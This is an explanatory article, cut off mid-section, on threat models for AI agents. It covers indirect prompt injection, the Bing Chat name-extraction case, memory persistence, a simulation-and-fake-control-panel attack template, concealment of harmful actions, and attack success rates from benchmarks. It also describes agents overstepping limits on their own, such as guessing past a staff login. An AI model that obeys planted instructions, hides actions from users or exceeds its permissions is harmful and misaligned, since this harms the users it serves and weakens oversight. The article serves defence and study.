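# How AI agents are turned to harm through websites, tools and other agents: a threat model

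## What an agent is and where it can be attacked

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading its surroundings, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a web browser, an email account, a command line or a payment service. People use agents to manage email, book hotels and write software. A chatbot's user reads its answer and decides what to do, but an agent's output goes straight to a tool, so a mistake or manipulation can cause a payment, a deleted file or a leaked password before anyone checks the output.

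Agents also read a lot of text that strangers wrote, such as web pages, incoming mail, descriptions of third-party tools and messages from other agents. Any of it can lead an agent to act against the person it serves. A threat model describes who might cause such harm, what they can reach and what they stand to gain. For agents, it also has to cover harm that happens without an attacker.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) treats securing an agent as a different problem from securing a plain language model, where filtering the input and output covers the whole exchange. An agent keeps information between sessions, plans over many steps, calls tools that have real effects and increasingly coordinates with other agents. Each of these features gives an adversary another place to attack.

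### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a kettle for under 40 euros, buy it, and email the delivery date to her flatmate. The agent has a browser, her saved payment card and access to her mailbox.

The program that runs the agent first assembles the context, which is all the text and images the model receives when it chooses its next action. The context starts with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the user's request. The model then writes a short structured passage that names a tool and fills in its settings, in this case a web search for kettles. A language model cannot open a web page by itself, so the program reads the passage, runs the search, adds the results to the end of the context and calls the model again. This time the model names a shop's product page. The program fetches that page and appends it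 too, with the price, the maker's description and thirty customer reviews. The next call may produce a command to put the kettle in the basket, and a later call may produce an email to the flatmate.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, reduces this cycle to four steps: plan, select a tool, execute, and update the state. The cycle repeats until the agent has met the goal, used up its budget or refused to continue. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that the program copies back into the context in later sessions.

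By the time the agent reaches the checkout, its context contains text from the developer, the user, the shop and thirty reviewers. Only the developer and the user are entitled to give the agent instructions, but the model computes its next action from all of this text. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) introduces the term "trust gap" for this situation, in which designers assume that what tools return is harmless even though outsiders can manipulate it.

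### Why planted text can work as an order

A language model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. The user's request and a product review the agent reads arrive in the same form. As Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". Developers can place markers around a web page to label it as data, and they can train a model to give the user's words priority. Both measures make the model less likely to obey the wrong text, but neither creates a separate channel for instructions.

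Older software had a similar weakness and largely overcame it. SQL is a language for querying databases, and in an SQL injection attack someone types a database command into an ordinary form field and the database runs it. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which they set the command in advance and the database engine can never interpret the visitor's input as part of it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no such fix. A database engine treats commands and data as different things, whereas inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it, and the system may do so. He concludes that developers may never eliminate the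 problem as they did with SQL injection. His argument rests on how current models work and does not prove that no future design could separate commands from data.

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that an agent reads during its task. An agent is hijacked when it carries out those instructions instead of its user's. In the kettle example, a reviewer could add a passage telling shopping assistants to look for a password-reset message in the mailbox and pass on its contents. The reviewer doesn't need a password or have to break into a computer. The attack works if the passage enters the context and the model acts on it.

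Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to produce material its maker has forbidden. He thinks confusing the two has done practical damage. A developer who believes the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer will see no reason to worry about an email assistant, even though its users could lose their data.

### The first full account of indirect prompt injection

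Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that an application fetches for a model. Early research on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They argued that having a model process an untrusted page comes close to running a stranger's code. The attacker needs almost no knowledge of the model and little technical skill, only a place to put text that the victim's application is likely to fetch.

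Researchers have described several routes by which an attacker's text can reach a model. The attacker can place it on a web page or in a code repository, perhaps using search-engine optimisation to draw visitors, or email it to an assistant that processes incoming mail. Users can also bring it in themselves by copying a snippet from the attacker's site and pasting it into a chat. To avoid detection, the attacker can put the text inside an image or use a short first instruction that tells the model to fetch a longer one elsewhere.

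The team built a mock chat application to test attacks on two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older text-davinci-003. They gave it tools for search, web pages, email, an address book and a small memory, and fed it prepared content. They also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, through the Edge browser's sidebar, which let the chatbot read whatever page the user had open. The team put its instructions to the chatbot in comments in the page's source code, which a browser does not display.

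In one Bing Chat session, the planted text gave the chatbot the goal of getting the user's real name without raising suspicion, but no method for doing so. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, asked about his plans and work, learned that he was a journalist, and asked whether he wrote under his own name. Once it had his name, it offered him a link ending in a code made from it, so clicking could have sent the name to the attacker. In the mock application, a planted email caused the assistant to read the address book and forward the same instructions to the contacts in it, spreading them like a computer worm. In another test, the assistant saved part of the planted text in its memory. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read back the last conversation, when it began following the attacker's instructions again.

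These results show only that the attacks can work. Greshake and colleagues gave qualitative examples, several of them against mock targets, and reported no success rates. An attack on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot was much less effective when the planted comment was inside a larger program. Two of their observations still apply to current systems. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak prompt but obeyed such prompts when they came from a web page, so checking only what the user types leaves the system open to prompts in pages. The journalist session also showed that an attacker can state an aim and leave the method to the model. How often a given model obeys planted text has to be measured, and the rates vary widely between models and tests.

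### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

Planted text is dangerous because the agent can do things that the author of the text cannot. An agent that obeys such text is a confused deputy, an old computer security term for a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a lightly altered story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Engineers wanted the compiler to record usage statistics, so they gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and one of them supplied the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system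 let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's extra permission. The code was correct when it was written, but it became unsafe once the compiler had authority from two sources, its caller and its own licence, and could not state which one it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file would then have had no capability for it to pass to the compiler.

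The kettle agent fits the definition because it can read the user's mailbox and the reviewer cannot. If the review leads the agent to open the mailbox, the mail service receives a valid request from an authorised program and grants it, as Tymshare's operating system did. At Tymshare, however, the compiler's own caller misdirected it, whereas here the caller is the victim and a stranger misdirects the agent. David C argues that a programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" and designers should use conventional code to limit what it can do. Several defensive designs use this idea.

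Willison's lethal trifecta is a narrower test for users who combine tools themselves. Its three criteria are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that meets all three is open to exfiltration, which means it can be made to send private data to someone not entitled to it.

An email assistant that reads and sends mail meets every condition, because the inbox is private, anyone can send mail to it, and outgoing mail leaves the system. In Willison's example, a stranger emails the assistant instructions to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them. If the assistant could only draft mail for the user to send, planted text might still distort a summary, but the assistant could not automatically send out the reset messages unless it had another way to transmit data. Willison warns that these other ways are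 hard to count. For example, when the assistant loads an image from a web address or shows the user a link to click, the address itself can contain stolen text.

The three ingredients can also come from different suppliers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and users combine servers from different sources. Sometimes a single server supplies all three ingredients. GitHub's official server could read issues filed by anyone, open private code repositories, and publish text through pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found exfiltration flaws since April 2023. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave, which left the model as likely to follow planted instructions as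 before.

The trifecta tests only for data theft. An agent that can delete files but cannot send anything passes the test, yet a planted instruction could still make it empty the disk. The confused deputy also covers this case, so it is the better general description, but the trifecta is easier to apply to a particular set of tools.

### Three origins of harmful behaviour

When an agent breaks into an account, the harm can originate in three ways, which may look the same to the account's owner. A hijacked agent serves a third party. An agent with a malicious operator serves the person or organisation running it, who wants the harm. In self-initiated harm, the agent takes a harmful action to complete its assigned task, with no third party directing it. For example, a user might ask for the cheapest kettle available, and the agent might find a discount reserved for a shop's employees and guess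 its way past the staff login, although the user never asked it to.

Security papers differ in which threats they cover. Chu's survey excludes human misuse of AI, such as writing malicious software, because a separate literature covers it. The survey does include agents' ability to find and exploit software flaws, and it cites Anthropic's disclosure of an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list an insider among their adversaries, a developer who can plant instructions in the system prompt or switch off logging, but they focus on developers' unintended mistakes.

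An investigator needs a record of what was in the agent's context to tell the origins apart. In a hijacking, the record contains an outsider's instruction in something the agent read. With a malicious operator, the instruction is in the request or the system prompt. In a self-initiated case, the record contains a legitimate task and no instruction to take the harmful action. The Bing Chat session was a hijacking because the goal came from the planted text, even though the persuasion techniques came from the model. An operator who tells an agent to get a result by any means, and does not ask how, is a borderline case between malice and self-initiated harm.

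The origin also affects which protections can work. Reducing an agent's powers limits the damage if it is hijacked or pursues its task overzealously, but does little against a malicious operator, who decides what powers to grant. Protection against such an operator depends on the model's refusals, monitoring by the model's provider, and the target's own defences.

### Five questions for describing a case

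We can compare different attacks, such as a fraudulent web page and a compromised software package, by asking five questions about each. Who is the adversary, and what can they write to? How does the attack reach the agent? What privileges does the agent have? What harm follows? Who could notice the attack?

Attacking an agent takes very little access. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* lists public reviews, comments and calendar invitations as places where anyone can plant instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) makes the usual assumptions that the attacker can write to outside resources the agent will later retrieve, but cannot alter the agent, its system prompt or the user's request. It also assumes that the tools and services are not malicious and only host what the attacker wrote. Stronger attackers,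 who fall outside these assumptions, may publish a malicious plugin or take over a service the agent relies on.

An adversary can manipulate an agent without giving it commands. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* describes attacks that exploit the lack of isolation between trusted and untrusted data in the agent's context. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* describes attacks on navigation, in which manipulated tool outputs trap an agent in loops. A filter that looks only for commands would miss these loops. In over 11,000 task runs on five leading agents, most of the agents entered such loops in nearly every run and wasted half their permitted steps. The few agents that resisted false content still entered the loops at high rates.

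Self-initiated harm has no adversary, so the first question is what pressure in the task produced the behaviour. The agent might have a target it cannot reach by permitted means, or an obstacle such as a login page might keep it from its goal.

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources, divides an attack into stages. The attacker inserts content somewhere, the agent comes across it, the model interprets it as an instruction or as evidence, and an action follows. The effect may then persist in memory or spread to other agents, and the last stage is detection and recovery. Insertion and action may be far apart in time and involve different components. The attack crosses trust boundaries, which are lines in a system that data or commands should cross only after a check. These include the boundaries between outside content and the context, between memory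 and a new session, between an agent and its tools, and between one agent and another. An account of a case should identify the boundary where the check was missing or failed.

Privileges are the accounts, data, money and commands that an agent can use. David C recommends assuming that an injection can do whatever an attacker with direct access to the same tools could do. Some companies give an agent the same permissions as the employee it works for. John "Four" Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice president of security and privacy, said in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) that this idea can break down, partly because automation blurs whom an agent is working for. Even when that is clear, an employee's permissions usually exceed what one task needs. The kettle task, for example, requires a payment of up to 40 euros and one outgoing message,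 but not access to years of old mail.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish harmful outcomes from enablers. Data theft, fraud and wasted computing resources are outcomes. Gaining extra privileges or a lasting foothold in an agent's memory is an enabler, because it lets the attacker do more but does not yet harm the victim. This distinction affects how to interpret an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal in a given test. Researchers can define that goal as gaining a foothold or as stealing data.

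Users often have little chance of noticing an attack. Browsers do not show comments in a page's source, so an injection can be hidden there, and Greshake and colleagues judged that only a manual review of the code would reveal their injection against Copilot. Chu describes a harder case, in which a document from a routine search corrupts an agent's memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing unusual to detect at either time. A bank may notice what the user misses and question a payment, and a company that logs its agents' tool calls can look for failures. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, so a run of failed calls may give early warning.

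### Six kinds of trap, by the part of the agent they target

The questions describe single cases, while *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues on the preprint site SSRN, covers the whole field. It defines a trap as content in a web page or other digital resource engineered to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent, and it sorts traps by the part of the agent's operation they target.

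| Class | Target | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Uses the gap between what a page displays and what the agent's software reads | Instructions in source-code comments, or in text the same colour as the background |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slants the material without giving an open command | Authoritative-sounding praise that tilts a product summary |
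| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Plants false or dormant entries in stores that the agent consults later | Fabricated documents in a company wiki |
| Behavioural control | Action | Gives explicit commands that redirect the agent's abilities | Text that induces an agent to send private files to the attacker |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | Exploits the similar reactions of agents that share an environment | A false news item that sets off simultaneous selling by trading agents |
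| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Uses the agent's output to mislead the person who approves its work | A harmless-looking technical summary that a tired reviewer accepts |

The classes overlap, as Franklin and colleagues acknowledge. An invisible comment that instructs an agent to forward mail is content injection because it is hidden in the page, and also behavioural control because it is meant to direct what the agent does. Semantic manipulation is the hardest class to distinguish from ordinary web content, since a biased product page written for human shoppers may sway an agent in the same way.

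The evidence for the six classes is uneven. Franklin and colleagues cite experiments on working agents for content injection and behavioural control, including tests in which agents gave up passwords and local files. They describe the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as "a more theoretical attack surface anticipated to emerge as agent economies achieve scale". Matija Franklin, the first author, sounded more certain in a post on X, which The Decoder quotes in *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*. He wrote that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type of trap has a documented proof of concept.

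The paper's sources support its own wording better than they support the post's. For systemic traps, the paper cites the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which trading algorithms amplified one large sell order, and false traffic reports that can steer drivers into a jam. Neither involved language-model agents. The closest evidence is a study in which a manipulated image, placed in one agent's memory, spread through pairwise conversations to almost every agent in a large population. For human-in-the-loop traps, the paper cites an incident report on summarising tools that repeated hidden ransomware commands to users as repair instructions, and it calls the deliberate targeting of overseers largely unexplored. Researchers can demonstrate one part of an attack long before anyone carries out the whole attack against a deployed system.

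Two other reviews sort the field differently. Truong-Le and colleagues classify attacks by the mechanism that makes them work, and count 284 distinct attacks in eight classes. Attacks on tools, MCP servers and the action layer form the largest class, while prompt injection and action hijacking appear in the widest range of papers. Chu places 116 papers on a grid of seven system layers and four timescales. Only 6.3 per cent of the placements are for slow attacks on the upper layers, which cover coordination between agents, the wider supply of tools and models, and governance. A single author did the coding, and nobody checked it independently. Chu considers the threats in this part of the grid the most severe. These figures measure what researchers have published, not how often criminals use each method. A rarely studied class may be rare in practice or may have been overlooked.

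The DeepMind map covers hijacking and related manipulation by outsiders. It does not cover operators who want the harm, or agents that get past a staff login because the task seemed to require it.

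## How often models obey planted instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates, which Greshake and colleagues did not give for their attacks. The rates come from a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Gray Swan AI, a company that tests models by attacking them, ran it for three weeks with a prize pool of $40,000. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, in 41 scenarios.

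### How the competition worked

Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and let the participant insert text at one point in something the agent would read, such as a review, a comment in a code file or an advertisement on a booking site. In 18 scenarios the agent called tools for jobs such as shopping, finance and home automation. In 15 it worked on code in a software repository, and in 8 it operated a graphical interface by reading screenshots and controlling a mouse and keyboard (known as "computer use").

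The organisers chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's assigned work. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox holds a message about a critical deadline and a marketing email whose text the attacker controls. The attacker uses that text to instruct the agent to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the agent does both and gives the user an ordinary-looking summary of the other mail. Marking mail as read is routine for an email assistant, and the user may not learn of the deadline until it has passed.

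An attack generally succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and left it out of its final message. A program compared the agent's tool calls with the attacker's target, and a language model graded the final message for signs of the attack. Thirty-two scenarios used both tests, 7 checked only the action and 2 checked only the message. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to read only the final message. Most products also keep a log of tool calls, but the logs are usually too long and complex for a person to inspect.

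### What the participants achieved

Participants hijacked every model, with 8,648 successes in all. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the two main rounds, which covered 37 scenarios, participants hijacked Gemini in all 37 and Opus in 13. The reported rates exclude the other four scenarios, which belonged to a trial round.

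The rates divide successes by all attempts, including the many that participants never submitted for judging. The overall rate for the competition on this basis was 3.2 per cent. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt, and 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 attempts they submitted succeeded.

Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools, in 4.82 per cent of attempts, compared with 3.13 per cent for computer use and 2.51 per cent for coding. This order may partly reflect the test design, because the organisers based the coding scenarios on transcripts of real coding sessions and suspect that the models' safety training included similar material. The order also did not hold for every model. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16.2 per cent of computer-use attempts and 8.9 per cent of tool-use attempts. Opus 4.5 was also weakest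 at computer use, at 1.1 per cent.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found a weak negative correlation that could easily be chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85 per cent on it, but the attack success rate was 8.5 per cent for Gemini and 4.8 per cent for Kimi. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the stronger models did resist better, with rates of 1.3 per cent for Haiku, 1.0 for Sonnet and 0.5 for Opus. A developer's training methods seem to matter more than a model's general ability.

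The organisers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others, to see which worked on models other than their original target. The 44 attacks in this set that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1 per cent of the time. An attack that beats the most resistant model is therefore likely to work widely, although 44 attacks is a small sample. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that such attacks exploit a weakness in how all these models learn to follow instructions, whereas simpler attacks rely on gaps that stronger safety training closes.

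One template supports their view. With only small changes of wording, it succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against 9 models. It presented the conversation as a simulation and supplied a fake control panel, which led the models to treat the planted text as privileged commands. One participant contributed all 63 of these attacks. Across the whole competition, imitating the model's own reasoning was the most successful of 27 strategies, but its success rate of 4.3 per cent was barely higher than those of the next two.

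### Why the rates are an upper bound, and on what

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. Participants could read the conversation up to the attack, knew the exact action they had to provoke, and could see which tools the agent had already used. Someone who plants a review on a shopping site would have to discover all of this separately. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters around their models.

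Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a task before it acts. The organisers turned it off so that models with and without the feature competed on similar terms, though developers commonly sell agents with it switched on. Reasoning may help an agent resist attacks. In the replay, attacks worked on Kimi K2 30 per cent of the time with reasoning and 35 per cent without it, but this comparison covers only one model.

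The bound covers only a single turn. An agent could make several tool calls within that turn, but the attacker could not respond to what it did and build up pressure over a longer exchange. The rates also average beginners' guesses with experts' refined attacks. When the organisers replayed successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who has found text that works on Opus 4.5 therefore has a far higher chance of success than 0.5 per cent.

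Several companies whose models were tested also helped with the competition. Anthropic proposed it, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the paper's co-authors. Gray Swan, which built the tests and wrote the paper, hid the models' names from participants and shuffled their order so that attackers could not easily single out one company's model.

### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

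Even a rate of 0.5 per cent can be a serious risk, Dziemian and colleagues argue, because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside texts a day. Suppose an agent meets n attacks, each with probability p of success, and the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that a given attack fails is 1 − p, so the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is

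1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attack independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39 per cent after 100 attacks and 99 per cent after 1,000. It passes 50 per cent at the 139th attack. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5 per cent, it passes 50 per cent at the eighth attack.

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, however, so n should count only the texts that contain an attack. If a share q of all texts contains an attack, each text has a q × p chance of hijacking the agent. Suppose, for illustration, that one text in 10,000 is hostile and that p is 0.5 per cent. An agent that reads 1,000 texts then has a 0.05 per cent chance of being hijacked. A company that runs such agents for a million users should still expect about 500 hijackings. The risk can be higher for a user whom an attacker targets, since anyone who knows the user's email address can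 send repeated hostile messages to the assistant that reads them.

Attacks are also not independent. If one attack in 200 always works on a certain model and the other 199 never do, the average success rate is 0.5 per cent, as before, but an attacker who picks one at random and sends it 1,000 times has only a 0.5 per cent chance of any success. The expected number of successes is still five, as it would be if the attempts were independent, because an attack that works succeeds all 1,000 times. Dependence makes it less likely that any hijacking happens, but it also means that one web page may hijack every agent built on the same model.

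Tests with repeated attempts show the effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks succeeded against the model on 4.7 per cent of single attempts. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, taken from Anthropic's system card, the safety document published with a model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results for a newer model on a benchmark of indirect injections. The last column below shows the formula's result for each one-attempt rate.

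| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38% after 10; 99% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injections | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | About 3% after 15 |

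The measured figures are lower than the formula's in every row. One reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Attacks succeed in the easy ones within the first few attempts, which leaves only the hard ones for later attempts. When p varies between scenarios, applying the formula to the average p always overestimates the success rate. Even so, 100 attempts raised the success rate against Opus 4.5 from about one in twenty to nearly two in three.

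### Starting to obey and finishing the attack

An agent can accept an attacker's instructions and then fail to carry them out. In the kettle example, it might open the mailbox as the planted review demanded and then forward the wrong message. WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web agents by Evtimov and colleagues, measures the two stages separately. Agents began to follow simple, hand-written injections in up to 86 per cent of cases, but completed the attacker's goal in at most 17 per cent. The smaller figure is closer to the damage done, but people often quote only the larger one, as if all of those attacks had succeeded. The smaller figure is still weak reassurance when agents failed through lack of skill, because a more capable model that was equally willing to obey would complete more of the attacks.

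The Arena's concealment requirement has the opposite effect, because it excludes some attacks that achieved their goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its final message passed the concealment check in about 53 per cent of those, which gives the published rate of 8.5 per cent. For Opus 4.5, the final message passed in 24 per cent of the cases where the agent carried out the harmful action. If we count all harmful actions, whether or not the user could see them, the rate is about twice the published one for Gemini and four times for Opus. A visible trace can help a user undo some harm, such as by restoring an email the agent has hidden, but it comes too late to stop a payment that has already gone through.

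*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the full record of what an agent did to score its safety, its awareness of the attack and its usefulness separately. The scores are separate because an agent may avoid harm without noticing anything wrong, recognise the attack and cause harm anyway, or stay safe by refusing the user's whole task. Across twelve models, agents that reached a safe outcome frequently failed to recognise the attack, so a low attack success rate is poor evidence that an agent can warn its user.

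### LivePI: the same attacks against working accounts

Many benchmarks simulate the agent's surroundings, which leaves open how a complete product would behave. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) used working services to test OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own machines. The researchers installed it on a rented server and gave it web access, test accounts for email and three chat services, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a limited sum. Each of the 169 cases combines a place to plant text, a way to disguise the instruction and one of five goals, such as stealing protected information, changing security settings or transferring cryptocurrency. One disguise puts the harmful step last on an ordinary-looking checklist, and another uses a forged series of approvals to make the action appear authorised.

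In LivePI, Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the planted content affected the agent's behaviour and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judged the records, and the researchers also inspected any evidence an action should have left, such as a sent email or a transaction. Total success rates ranged from 10.7 to 29.6 per cent across five models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are well above the Arena's, but they are not directly comparable because LivePI uses a fixed set of prepared attacks and does not require concealment, while the Arena's denominator includes every failed experiment by its participants.

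Attacks through group chats worked on every model. A stranger in a shared WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack group mentioned the agent and told it directly what to do. The software that runs an agent may pass such a message to the model in a role meant for instructions, so the model may not be the only component at fault. Group chats were 15 of the 169 cases, or 8.9 per cent. If all 15 succeeded against the most resistant model, only about three attacks succeeded against it through email, files, web pages and code repositories combined. The overall success rate therefore depends heavily on how many cases of each kind the designers included.

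Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence that filters incoming text and then checks each proposed tool call before it runs. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it stopped every harmful action in the benchmark or sent it to a person for review, and it interrupted 1 per cent of 899 tool calls on harmless work. They tailored the defence to this benchmark and warn against treating it as general protection. Adaptive attacks, which are revised repeatedly to beat a particular defence, have broken other defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

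### Newer models

The Arena tested models from 2025, and developers have since reported large improvements. Most of the published figures come from the developers' system cards. Some results come from the developer's own tests, and others from attacks or benchmarks supplied by Gray Swan.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks in the company's automated tests of indirect injection, up from 96.23 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the Sol result as a 3.77 per cent attack success rate. The attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so the tests may favour a model trained against similar attacks. The card also reports a separate evaluation by Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks from two competition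 rounds in 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded against Astra 8.5 per cent of the time.

| Model | Test | Source of the test | Attack success | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Automated indirect injections | OpenAI | 0.21% | 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Competition attacks, 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 8.5% | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injections, 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 2.0% | 5.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

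The two Gray Swan rows are not comparable. The comparison published by Schneier on Security gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 20.0 per cent after 15 attempts, while OpenAI reports 27.0 per cent for the same model. The sets of attacks or the settings must have differed. Improvement from one model to the next within a single document is better evidence than a ranking across companies.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's own finding that no attack succeeded in 129 web-browsing scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of independent attacks, a true success rate of 2.3 per cent would still produce no successes about one time in twenty, so the test can't rule out a rate that high. Attackers on the open web can also revise their methods after a model's release.

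Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but it refused requests from malicious users less often than the other models Anthropic compared. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in operating graphical interfaces.

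Graphical interfaces were also a weak point for earlier Anthropic models. According to the card for Opus 4.6, no attacks succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, whereas the 17.8 per cent success rate in the earlier table came from a graphical interface with extended reasoning. VentureBeat reports that added safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent. A single rate for a model can therefore mislead a buyer whose agents work mainly through graphical interfaces.

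The measured attack success rate for Opus 4.5 varied widely between tests. Attacks succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time in the Arena and 2.5 per cent of the time when the organisers replayed successful attacks. The strong attacks in Gray Swan's other benchmark succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on the first attempt. In Anthropic's own browser test, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and 8.0 per cent of its attacks succeeded. New safeguards around the model reduced that rate to 1.4 per cent.

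Some developers publish too little for even this kind of comparison. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 covered four settings and showed how attackers' success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score on known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3.x models. OpenAI has since published repeated-attempt results for Astra and retired two older tests because recent models no longer failed them.

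A fall in the published rates may also partly reflect developers' familiarity with the attacks. After the Arena, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models to support research on defences. Training on these attacks could improve a model's scores on later benchmarks built from similar attacks more than its resistance to new ones. Competitions with new scenarios reduce this problem, and Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold them every quarter.

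Resisting injection is also only one part of an agent's safety. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks that cover direct misuse, indirect injection and breaking constraints to reach a goal. They found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.10. Some disagreement is expected because the benchmarks test different risks, and a buyer cannot infer from a good injection score that a model will refuse a malicious user or respect a login barrier.

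## Web pages written to defraud agents

Published attack success rates come from tests in which researchers or competitors supply the attacks. To learn what attackers try on the open web, security companies search for hostile pages and run their own agents against them. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes two campaigns. In one, an attacker tries to make coding agents buy a worthless software licence. In the other, an attacker promotes a fake copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings.

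### The three-dollar licence

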